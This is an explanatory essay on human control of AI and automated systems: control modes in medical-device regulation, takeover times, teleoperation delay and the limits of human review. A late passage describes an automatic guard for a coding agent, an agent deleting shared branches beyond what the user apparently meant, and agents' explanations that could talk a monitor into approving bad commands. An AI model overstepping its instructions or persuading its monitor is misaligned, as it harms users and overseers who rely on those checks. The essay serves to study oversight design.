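# Direct Control, Supervisory Control and No Control of AI Systems

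## The sense, decide and act cycle and the three control modes

Regulatory writers on medical devices use the terms direct control, supervisory control and no control to describe when, if ever, the people responsible for an AI system can intervene in its actions. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and then waits for a human before it continues. Under supervisory control, it works by itself while a human watches and can intervene. Under no control, it works by itself and no human can intervene in time. The modes do not depend on how advanced the software is, so even a very simple device can run under no control.

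Defibrillators, which give the heart an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm, come in versions that fit each mode. A semi-automatic one analyses the rhythm, charges, and waits for a rescuer to press the shock button. A fully automatic one gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself, unless the rescuer switches it off in the few seconds between. One implanted in the chest detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers the shock before the patient or a doctor could intervene. Most of these devices use fixed detection rules rather than machine learning, but that doesn't affect which mode they fit.

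### How the cycle runs

A machine that acts on its surroundings does so in a loop. It receives information through its sensors, processes it with control software, and acts on the analysis. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on human control over weapons, takes this description from robotics and names the steps sense, think and act. Writers on medical devices use "decide" instead of "think". The action changes the surroundings, the sensors pick up the change, and the loop starts again.

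In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. Software compares the reading with a target, estimates where the level is heading and computes a dose, which a pump delivers. Later readings reflect both that dose and anything the wearer has eaten since. The sensor can drift, the forecast can be wrong and the pump can block, and an error early in the loop affects the steps that follow.

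What a person can change depends on when in the loop they intervene. They can correct the glucose reading before the software uses it, or refuse the dose after the software has chosen it but before the pump delivers it. Once the pump is running, they can only stop the rest of the dose, and after the insulin has gone in, they can only treat its effects. The ICRC adds that a system may have more than one loop open to intervention, such as a low-level loop for a specific function and a higher one for general goals. A wearer who changes the glucose target is intervening in the higher loop, which affects later doses but not the one being delivered.

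### The three modes as Cobbaert defines them

Koen Cobbaert, a regulatory specialist at the device maker Philips, set out the three modes in a 2021 figure called "Types of Controllability". For each mode, the figure shows a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, with a short caption. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society handbook *Software as a Medical Device*. The handbook defines controllability as the ability of an external operator to intervene in a machine learning device, or deactivate it, in a timely manner.

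The caption describes direct control as the AI performing a task and then waiting for the user to act before it continues. It does not specify where in the cycle the AI pauses. The insulin software could compute a dose and wait for a person to act before delivering it, or it could deliver a dose and wait for permission to give another. Both arrangements fit the caption, but only the first protects the patient from a wrong first dose. Direct control therefore guards against a given harm only if the AI's task ends before the step that can cause that harm.

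Under supervisory control, the AI senses, decides and acts on its own, while the user supervises and can intervene when required. The user can do so at any point while there is still something to prevent. If a distracted nurse does nothing, a device under direct control stops, whereas one under supervisory control carries on.

The caption for no control matches the one for supervisory control almost word for word until its last clause, where the user cannot intervene in a timely fashion. The AI does the same things in both modes, so nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the software. They differ in what the human can do. Under no control, a person chooses to switch the device on and may review its record later, but nobody can change the outcome during the cycle.

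A note to the figure defines a hybrid device as one with direct or supervisory control on certain functions and no control on others. Many automated insulin systems adjust the background flow of insulin by themselves but wait for the wearer to confirm the larger dose before a meal. That confirmation is direct control. A pump like this would be a hybrid device in Cobbaert's sense if it also had a function that acted too fast for anyone to stop.

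### From the Red Cross to the device industry

The scheme can be traced to the ICRC report already described, published in August 2019. In June 2018 the ICRC had brought together experts in robotics and AI to learn what civilian experience could teach about weapons. The report defines three "modes of control", which differ from Cobbaert's three. In direct control, a human operator constantly controls the system's functions, on the spot or remotely. In shared control, the operator controls some functions directly while the machine runs others under the operator's supervision, as when a person aims an armed drone that flies itself. In supervisory control, the robot performs its tasks autonomously and the operator can give instructions or take over.

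COCIR's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (May 2021) brought the subject into medical regulation. COCIR, the European trade association of the radiological, electromedical and healthcare IT industry, wrote the paper while the European Commission was preparing legislation on AI, to argue that healthcare needed no new framework because existing law on devices and data protection was adequate. The paper cites the ICRC report and includes a figure titled "Types of controllability", with the same note on hybrid devices as Cobbaert's.

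Cobbaert's role at COCIR explains the resemblance. IPI Academy's course brochure, *Developing and Managing Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, introduces Cobbaert as chair of COCIR's software focus group and an employee of Philips. *Book Release* (Toms, 2021) announced the RAPS handbook on 31 May 2021, the same month as the COCIR paper, and it is unclear which text came first. The contents of the handbook's second edition, *Software as a Medical Device* (Cobbaert, Bos and colleagues), again list a figure called "Types of Controllability", but it has moved from the chapter on AI to Cobbaert's chapter on user experience design. They also list several sections on the EU's AI Act, the sort of new framework that COCIR had thought unnecessary.

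None of this makes the three definitions wrong. They describe arrangements that exist, and a regulator could use them to argue for stricter rules as easily as a manufacturer could for lighter ones. The association's interest matters more where the text moves from defining no control to recommending it, because a passage there changes the meaning of its ICRC source. The ICRC describes shared control as a way around the weaknesses of both people and machines. People have a limited attention span and field of perception, and they suffer from stress and fatigue. Machines have limited decision-making capacity, sensing uncertainties and limited situational awareness (knowledge of the present state of the device and its surroundings). The COCIR paper attributes the machine's weaknesses to the surgeon instead, saying that an AI-based robot for eye surgery may require taking the human out of the loop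 because of the user's limited decision-making capacity, limited situational awareness and sensing uncertainties.

The claim may still be true of eye surgery. COCIR's own reason, given in a footnote, is that computers can handle a situation much faster than a signal can travel from a person's eye to the brain and on to the hands. But the ICRC report doesn't support the claim. It gives the same three shortcomings as reasons to keep a person involved, and the ICRC's general rule is that complex tasks and surroundings call for more direct human control, especially where a failure could kill or injure.

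### Words that change their meaning

These texts use the same terms in different senses, "direct control" most of all. For the ICRC, it means that a human operates the function all the time, which rules out autonomy in that function. In Cobbaert's figure, it means that the AI does a piece of work alone and then waits. A surgeon who moves a robotic arm with hand controls has direct control in the ICRC's sense, but the arm has no obvious place in the figure's captions because no AI is performing a task. In the British guidance *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, the software exercises direct control over a device.

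The meaning of "autonomous" also varies between sources. The ICRC applies it to any system or function that closes the loop without further human intervention, including one that a person supervises. It reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 existing weapon systems that meet its definition of an autonomous weapon, and notes that a human supervises almost all such weapons in real time. These weapons generally run on simple rule-based software and make little use of machine learning. COCIR and Cobbaert reserve the word for devices that offer no means of timely intervention. A supervised air defence gun that its crew can stop in time is therefore autonomous by the ICRC's definition but not by Cobbaert's.

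COCIR calls devices that humans control or supervise "heteronomous", from the Greek for being under another's law. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), uses the term more broadly, for systems on a spectrum from no external control to direct control. An implanted defibrillator is therefore heteronomous under TS 8200 but not under COCIR's definition. The difference arises because ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard on which TS 8200 builds, reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, which no defibrillator does.

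Even controllability has two meanings. COCIR took its definition, which includes a requirement of timeliness, from a 2019 draft of ISO/IEC 22989. TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system, with no time limit. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. The introduction states a preference for handing over control within reasonable time, and later clauses deal with the transfer, but a slow intervention still meets the definition. The controller need not be human. It could be an automatic guard, a separate mechanism that blocks or stops an action without a person. The same device can therefore be controllable under TS 8200 and under no control in Cobbaert's scheme. If a manufacturer claims controllability without naming the definition,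 a hospital cannot tell from that claim whether its staff could prevent an injury.

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are also used inconsistently. COCIR equates the first with direct control and the second with supervisory control, and credits the distinction to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and its assessment list of July 2020. But the paper then applies the ICRC's conditions for intervention by a human on the loop (awareness, time and a mechanism) to the human in the loop. RAPS likewise says that a car needs a human in the loop if its driver must monitor it and take over when necessary, although by the footnote's definitions that driver is on the loop.

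The expert group's third category, "human-in-command", is the capability to oversee the overall activity of an AI system, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. This category can accompany any of the three control modes, so it is not equivalent to no control. For example, a cardiology department that decides which patients receive an implanted defibrillator is in command of the device, but the device still delivers each shock under no control.

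Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures taken beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for governance and review after the event. COCIR combines the two under the heading "Controllability – human oversight". For the eye surgery robot, it proposes continuous oversight and periodic review of results, for individual patients or for groups. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the periodic review is oversight, because it comes too late for the present patient, though it can help the next. Manheim and Homewood also use "control" more broadly than Cobbaert does, to include limits that engineers build in. A fuel injection pump works too fast for any human to oversee, so its designers control it by specifying in advance what it may do. In the device literature, "no control" means no timely human control, regardless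 of how tightly the engineers have bounded the device.

### Other scales side by side

Three older or better-known scales can be compared with the three control modes. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it informs the human in time to stop the action. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the human afterwards. At level 10, the computer decides everything, including whether to act and whether to report. The driving automation levels of SAE International, an engineering body, run from 0 to 5. The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapon systems.

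| Control mode | Human and loop | Sheridan and Verplank | Driving levels | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | In the loop | Level 5 | None (poor match) | Semi-autonomous (poor match after launch) |
| Supervisory control | On the loop | Level 6 | Level 2; Level 3 (poor match) | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| No control | Out of the loop | Level 10; levels 7 to 9 (poor match) | Levels 4 and 5 (poor match) | Autonomous (poor match) |

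The poor matches arise because each scale classifies systems by something other than timely intervention. Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 9 concern whether the computer reports its actions to the human. A computer that waters a field and reports afterwards may still leave the farmer hours to turn off the tap, if he notices the watering.

The driving levels describe who has to drive. RAPS notes that at Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver monitors it and stays ready to intervene at once. This is supervisory control as long as the driver can react in time. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals, so nobody is supervising until then. At Levels 4 and 5 the car does not rely on a person to take over, though at Level 4 this applies only within set conditions. A passenger might still have a working stop button. No level corresponds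 to direct control, because a moving car generally cannot pause to wait for a person's approval. Direct control is possible for single functions, such as a lane change that the car proposes and makes only after the driver confirms it.

Under the weapons directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but the category includes missiles that home in on the target after launch. The operator of such a missile directly controls the choice of target but may have no control over the flight. The directive's "autonomous" category covers every weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including those that an operator supervises. The label "autonomous" alone therefore doesn't show whether a crew could call off an attack.

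### What follows from "in time"

Cobbaert's definition of controllability requires timeliness, so a stop button that nobody can use in time leaves the function under no control. Product descriptions can easily obscure this. Whether a person can use the button in time depends on the available time and the human response time. The available time runs from the first sign of a wrong action to irreversible harm. The human response time is how long a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the device needs to respond. If the human response time is longer than the available time, the button gives no control over that action, though it may have other uses, such as preventing a second wrong action.

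The ICRC gives the example of air defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before the operators supervising them could deactivate them. Because the systems had operators and a means of deactivation, anyone filling in a form would have entered "supervisory control", which would have been false for those engagements. Conversely, a device with no dedicated stop button can be under supervisory control if it works slowly enough for a nurse to see the trouble and disconnect it.

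It also follows that a control mode applies to a function in a given setting. The note on hybrid devices already refers to functions, and COCIR recommends that manufacturers describe the aspects for which a device provides human oversight or control. The setting matters because the available time and the human response time both depend on where the device is and who is with it. For example, an insulin pump that adjusts the background flow may be under supervisory control at lunch, when its wearer can check the reading and suspend delivery. At three in the morning, the software is the same but the wearer is asleep, so whether anyone can intervene in time depends on whether an alarm sounds and wakes the wearer, and on how quickly the glucose level is falling.

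The control mode can also change while the device is running. ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for control instructions or cannot execute them, and lists a communication interruption as one possible cause. A remotely supervised robot that keeps moving after its link drops has moved from supervisory control to no control, even though its software has not changed and nobody chose the switch.

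Manufacturers and others can choose where to draw the line around a function, and they can misuse that freedom. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line followed by a human quality check, which one can accurately present either as a single system with a human in the loop or as an automated line with separate oversight. A medical device manufacturer could combine a fast function with a slow one and use the pause in the slow one to justify calling the whole thing direct control. The remedy is to define each function narrowly enough that it has one kind of harm and one available time, and then to ask, for each place where people will use it, whether a particular person could stop that harm.

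## How much time a human needs to intervene

Each function has two time limits. The first is how long a person has to stop a wrong action, and the second is how long the machine can wait for a person before the delay does harm. A control mode can fail by missing either limit.

### Two clocks

Supervisory control depends on how long the supervisor has to stop a wrong action. Direct control works only if a person can decide what to do between the moment an action becomes necessary and the moment its absence does harm.

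For the same function, the time a human has to stop an action can differ greatly from the time the action can wait for a human's approval. A defibrillator's shock can't be undone once it is released, so a rescuer who only watched the machine would have no time to intervene. A patient in cardiac arrest needs the shock soon, but it can wait the few seconds a rescuer beside the machine needs to check that nobody is touching the patient and press a button. Defibrillation is therefore suited to a machine that waits for a human, not one that a human only watches. The warning before a fully automatic shock gives a watching rescuer a few more seconds to intervene. The ICRC similarly suggests that weapons designers could build in an alert and enough time for the operator to intervene or give permission before the system starts an attack.

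An estimate of how much time a human needs to intervene has to account for whether the person present can respond. When an implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm, the patient may be unconscious and alone, so a request for permission might never get an answer.

On a motorway, a wrong turn of the wheel or a failure to brake can cause a crash within seconds. A stop button doesn't always help, because stopping can also cause harm. The ICRC points out that interrupting a machine at once can be more dangerous than waiting. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops dead in fast traffic creates a new hazard. In such cases, pressing the button stops the machine's wrong action, but someone or something must then take over before inaction causes harm.

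The time available to intervene starts when a person could first notice a sign of the fault, which may be well after the fault occurs. If a glucose sensor reports every five minutes, a dangerous drop in glucose can go on for almost five minutes before any reading shows it. A sensor that reports more often, or an earlier alarm, therefore gives people more time to intervene.

### The steps between an alarm and a result

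Each step in the human response takes time. Suppose an infusion pump is delivering a drug too fast. A nurse hears the alarm, walks to the bed, reads the screen and works out whether the rate or the sensor is wrong. The nurse then decides whether to stop the drug or reduce it and presses the button, and the motor stops or slows. A louder alarm shortens only the first step. If the screen is confusing, the nurse may arrive promptly and still lose half a minute reading it.

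Research on automated cars uses a similar breakdown. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list the steps as perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet back to the controls, and steering or braking. Some experimenters separately time how long drivers take to look back at the road or put their hands on the wheel. The most common measure, takeover time, runs from a request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

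Takeover time is measured only until the driver touches the brake, so it excludes the time the car then needs to slow down. A short takeover time also does not mean that the driver has understood the situation, since a person can grab the wheel quickly and steer the wrong way.

### Takeover times measured in cars

Researchers have made many measurements with cars, because they can put a driver in a simulator, let the automation drive, and time how long the driver takes to take over when it reaches its limit. Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 such experiments, published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants who had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

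At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 91 metres in the 2.72 seconds before the driver's first input. The braking distance is additional.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures the spread among the 520 averages, not among individual drivers, so it can't be used to estimate how many drivers would be late. In their review, drivers varied much more in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82), so the situations that slow people down also make their response times harder to predict.

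The averages vary partly because drivers took longer when they thought they had more time. The highest average, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so. The figure of 2.72 seconds depends on the conditions tested, and designers who give people more warning should expect them to use some of the extra time.

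Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed, against staying alert (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s faster |
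| Takeover request, against none | 0.58 s faster |
| Audible request, against a visual one (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

Looking away from the road delayed drivers far less than holding something did. A handheld device added 1.33 seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels another 44 metres. Tasks that were mentally demanding but not visual had no significant effect in the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the data. Such tasks may still be dangerous, because the analysis covered takeover time, not takeover quality, as Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. A distracted driver may brake on time without noticing the car behind.

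Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise looked at the time budget, which runs from the takeover request to the collision or other limit. Radlmayr and Bengler judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds adequate. Both figures are far above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The extra time allows for slow drivers, the car's response and a considered manoeuvre, so driving rules that prescribe a warning period cannot simply use the average.

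Real takeovers may well be slower than these experiments suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, though it is somewhat reassuring that the realism of the simulator made no significant difference to the average times. Practice made people a full second faster on their second takeover. Participants also know that something is likely to happen, unlike a commuter whose car has driven without trouble for six months.

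The times measured for drivers also don't apply to a hospital, since a driver sits within reach of the controls and a nurse may be two rooms away. A pump maker could still use the same method by staging faults on a working ward, without telling the staff exactly when, and timing the whole sequence from the first sign of a fault until the pump stops.

### The chance of being in time

An average response time shorter than the deadline is weak evidence of safety, because safety depends on how often people respond too late. A few people take three or four times as long as the rest to take over. Martens and Zhang likewise describe collisions as the outliers of the distribution.

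A common way to represent such a tail is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows the ordinary bell curve. It needs two numbers, the median m (half the responses are faster and half slower) and the standard deviation s of the logarithms. The share of responses that miss a deadline d is then

share late = 1 − Φ( ln(d/m) / s )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

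If response times are lognormally distributed with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about 15% of responses will miss a 5-second deadline, even though the average response takes 3.4 seconds. This is because the deadline lies only ln(5/3)/0.5 = 1.02 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. The designer would have to allow 9.6 seconds to cut the misses to 1%, and about 14 seconds to cut them to one in a thousand.

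A log standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for drivers. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.48 if the times are lognormal. Across the studies, takeover times averaged 2.54 seconds for drivers with free hands and 3.61 seconds for those holding a device. If both groups' times are lognormal with this spread, about 5% of the first group and 18% of the second would miss a 5-second deadline. These percentages are rough because the conditions in those studies also differed in other ways, but they show that adding about one second to the average takeover time can more than triple the share of drivers who miss the deadline.

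The more often a human has to intervene, the more likely at least one response will be late. If each response independently has a 15% chance of being late, the chance of at least one late response in ten is about 80%.

The available time also varies, since an obstacle may appear 200 metres ahead or 80. If the available time has a median of 5 seconds and the same spread as the response time, nearly a quarter of responses come too late, compared with 15% under a fixed 5-second deadline. A manufacturer who compares only the average response time with the average available time would miss these late responses in both cases.

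The curve also assumes that everybody responds eventually, but some people are asleep, out of the room or no longer paying attention. If nobody can respond in 5% of cases, no deadline will bring the misses below 5%.

### Why delay limits a person who steers

The cases so far involve a single intervention. A person who steers continuously, such as a surgeon guiding a robotic arm over a video link, faces a different limit. They see how far the instrument is from where it should be, correct the error, watch the result, and correct again. If there is any delay in this loop, they are correcting an error that has already changed.

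Engineers have worked on this problem since the early decades of jet flight, and their best-known tool is Duane McRuer's crossover model of a human pilot. It applies to what *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) calls a compensatory system, one in which the operator sees only the error. McRuer's central idea is that people adapt to the machine. They handle a sluggish aircraft differently from a nimble one, so that pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way. As Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, puts it, the model represents the whole path from error to response by a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. In symbols,

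H(s) = C · e^(−τs) / s

Here H is the open-loop transfer function, which describes how pilot and machine together turn an error into a movement before that movement feeds back into the error. The variable s stands for frequency, as usual in control engineering, and is unrelated to the spread of response times above. The delay τ is in seconds. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) uses it to cover both transmission delays and the lags of nerves and muscles.

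C is the crossover frequency, in radians per second, and it measures how fast the person can usefully correct. For an error that swings back and forth at frequency ω, the response is C/ω times as large as the error, so the correction gets weaker as the swings get faster. When ω equals C, the response is as large as the error.

The limit follows from how late the response is. A full cycle is 2π radians. The integration puts the response a quarter of a cycle, or π/2, behind the error, and the delay adds a further ωτ. If the total reaches half a cycle, or π, the correction arrives when the error has reversed, and pushes it further in the wrong direction. That does no lasting damage as long as the response is smaller than the error, because the swings then die away. If it is as large or larger, they don't. The stability rule in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare is accordingly that the gain must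 drop to 1 before the lag reaches half a cycle. At the crossover frequency this means

π/2 + Cτ < π, and therefore Cτ < π/2

One full cycle at the crossover frequency, C, must last more than four times the delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, C must stay below about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.83 cycles per second. With a delay of 1 second, the limit falls to about 1.6 radians per second, or 0.25 cycles per second. The lecture gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical human delay, and any delay in the machine or the link adds to that.

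Control breaks down at the limit, so good control needs a margin. A person who keeps a margin of an eighth of a cycle can reach only half the limiting crossover frequency, about 2.6 radians per second with a 0.3-second delay. They can always gain stability by responding more gently, but the machine then moves slowly towards its target.

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) notes that the model holds only for frequencies around the crossover, and that engineers use an extended version where the pilot has to steady an unstable machine. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) describes it as a fixed representation of the pilot for control systems that do not change over time. It therefore does not fit an aircraft that has just lost an engine. The simple model also leaves out foresight, which lets a driver who sees a bend ahead begin to turn before any error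 appears and so make up for some of the delay. Most importantly, the model describes someone who is already steering and paying attention. A supervisor who must first notice the trouble needs the whole response time discussed earlier before facing the limit on steering.

### Move and wait

Experiments on remote manipulation showed how people behave when the delay is too long for continuous steering. Space flight made this a practical question. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) reports that a signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite. By the rule above, an operator with a six-second delay could steer stably only if a cycle at the crossover frequency lasted more than 24 seconds.

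Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell tested how delay affects remote manipulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* describes their first experiment, in which people used a simple remote gripper to grasp a small block under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. The delay made them slower, but they could still do the task. Some engineers had assumed that delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

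*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy of their own accord. They made a movement without watching its result, stopped until the delayed picture caught up, and then made the next one. Because they never corrected an error they could not yet see, the swings that the crossover model predicts did not build up. The waits made tasks take longer, but each wait added a known amount of time, so Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from the operator's performance without delay. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, a task with ten waits takes at least 35 seconds longer.

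Ferrell's gripper could only move in two directions and grasp, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for a more capable arm. Black tested this with an arm that copied the full range of the operator's arm and hand movements. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran a video tape through two recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They again moved and waited, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay slowed them most in the final positioning, which required the most precision. With three subjects the exact times mean little, but the agreement with Ferrell's result on a very different machine is good evidence for the move-and-wait strategy.

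Later work found operators switching to moving and pausing at delays as short as a quarter of a second. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study on delay in remote surgery, people guided a robotic arm along a path under delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, so the researchers had to impose a time limit and a set pace to prevent it.

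The weakness of moving and waiting at a set pace is that something important may happen during the wait. A block on a table stays where it is, but a surgeon who pauses for each picture while tissue is bleeding may find that the next picture shows a different problem. The operator avoids wrong actions by using up time on the second clock.

### From delay to supervisory control

Showing the operator a forecast can shorten the waiting. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes displays that draw a stick figure of the arm over the delayed picture, where a computer calculates the arm will be. The operator sees the expected result at once and can make several moves before stopping to check. But the forecast depends on the computer's model of the arm, so an unexpected obstacle appears only when the real picture arrives.

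The other way is to stop sending individual movements. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested an early version at MIT. An operator used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and lower it into a hole. The operator could steer the fingers directly or start one of three automatic routines, which gripped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, or lowered the block and let go. While a routine ran, the operator's steering had no effect, but the operator could switch the routine off. The routines followed fixed rules, without machine learning. McCandlish concluded from work with three subjects that this mode had some advantages when the task was hard to control directly.

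Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, developed the idea into a general proposal for work on the Moon and beyond, in which a computer-controlled remote unit would make limited decisions of its own while people supervised it from Earth. By Sheridan's account, the arrangement was also useful without a transmission delay, when the machine had to react faster than a distant operator could to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

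Supervisory control therefore began partly as a remedy for human slowness, and it works by giving the person less urgent decisions. An instruction to lift a block can arrive six seconds late without harm, but a correction would come too late if the block were slipping from the remote unit's fingers, so the unit has to tighten its grip itself. The operator supervises the task as a whole, but the response to the slip is under "no control" in Cobbaert's sense.

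The supervisor also has to anticipate problems. The ICRC notes that supervisory control requires knowing how the machine will behave in the future, so that the user can judge when to intervene, and that this requires predictable surroundings. A person on Earth who supervises a machine on the Moon sees what it was doing a few seconds ago, and their instructions take a few more seconds to reach it. If they wait until they can see that something has gone wrong, they may be too late.

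## Direct control: the AI waits for a human

Under direct control, the AI waits for approval, so a person always has time to stop a wrong action but may still approve it. The protection therefore depends on how often people notice errors in what the AI proposes. Researchers have measured this among doctors, radiologists and programmers.

### The approval step

Suppose a hospital uses a system that recommends insulin doses. It reads the patient's glucose level, calculates a dose of six units, displays it and waits. The nurse can accept the dose, change it to four units or refuse it, and the pump delivers nothing until the nurse approves a dose. The approval should cover only that dose and expire quickly, because the glucose level may change before a busy nurse gets to the screen.

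To judge the proposal, the nurse needs to know what the pump will do, which readings led to the dose, and whether anyone can reverse the effect. If the screen shows only "six units", the nurse can tell that six is an ordinary dose but not whether it is right for this patient. If the screen also shows that the reading came from a sensor fitted an hour ago, the nurse may suspect the sensor and do a finger-prick test. The test is valuable because it doesn't rely on the system's data.

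If nobody answers, a system under direct control does nothing, which is safe only if waiting does no harm. A product that goes ahead when a countdown runs out is not under direct control for that action, even if it has an "approve" button. Software agents that run unattended also need a rule for when nobody answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, a tool that uses a language model to write and run code. In auto mode, an automatic guard blocks risky actions, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the program stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

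A person can approve a whole plan or each action in it. Someone who approves a plan judges its aim and method at once, but doesn't see the exact commands that will follow. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. If the user had been approving each action, they would have seen the delete command. But a user who approves forty commands one at a time can lose track of their combined effect.

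Approving a plan therefore gives direct control over the plan but not over the actions that follow.

### What review catches and what it costs

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 proposals and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 120 and lets the other 80 through. In general,

errors let through = N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of proposals, p is the share that are wrong and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

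The reviewer will also refuse some correct proposals. A human override of a correct action is called a false intervention. If the reviewer refuses 3% of the 9,800 correct proposals, that makes 294 false interventions, more than twice the number of errors caught. At two minutes per case, the whole review takes 333 hours.

| Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors let through | False interventions | Reviewer hours per error caught |
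|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 120 | 80 | 294 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 294 | 8.3 |
| 0.2% | 60% | 12 | 8 | 299 | 27.8 |

Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review in the top row does more good than harm only if a wrong action is at least 2.5 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. A tenfold overdose of a dangerous drug is easily that harmful, but a badly timed appointment reminder may not be. In the bottom row, a wrong action has to be about 25 times as harmful, because the reviewer is just as good but the AI makes fewer errors, so nearly all the refusals are mistakes. An approval step that was worthwhile when a product was new can become hard to justify as the product improves, unless the remaining errors are very harmful.

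### Why reviewers miss errors

The bottom row optimistically assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed this bias to how people allocate attention. Checking takes effort, and people have little reason to check a machine that is usually right.

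A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case meets an error about every 100 minutes if 2% of the AI's proposals are wrong, and about every 17 hours if 0.2% are. After hundreds of correct proposals, the reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be correct too, and will usually be right.

Older research cited in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that time pressure makes people more likely to default to an AI's suggestion, especially if they know that it usually outperforms them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people also defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently.

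A reviewer who relies on the AI's own account of a case may be unable to see the AI's errors. If a model has misread a scan, its summary will probably leave out the finding that would expose the mistake. The account can also be persuasive. Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from its automatic guard, which is also a language model, so that the agent can't talk the guard into approving a bad command. When Anthropic let the guard read the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the guard did worse on a test set of cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Human reviewers who read an agent's explanations may be persuaded in the same way.

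### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several recent experiments measured what doctors do when a language model's advice is wrong. In each, the doctor made the final decision, much as a reviewer does under direct control.

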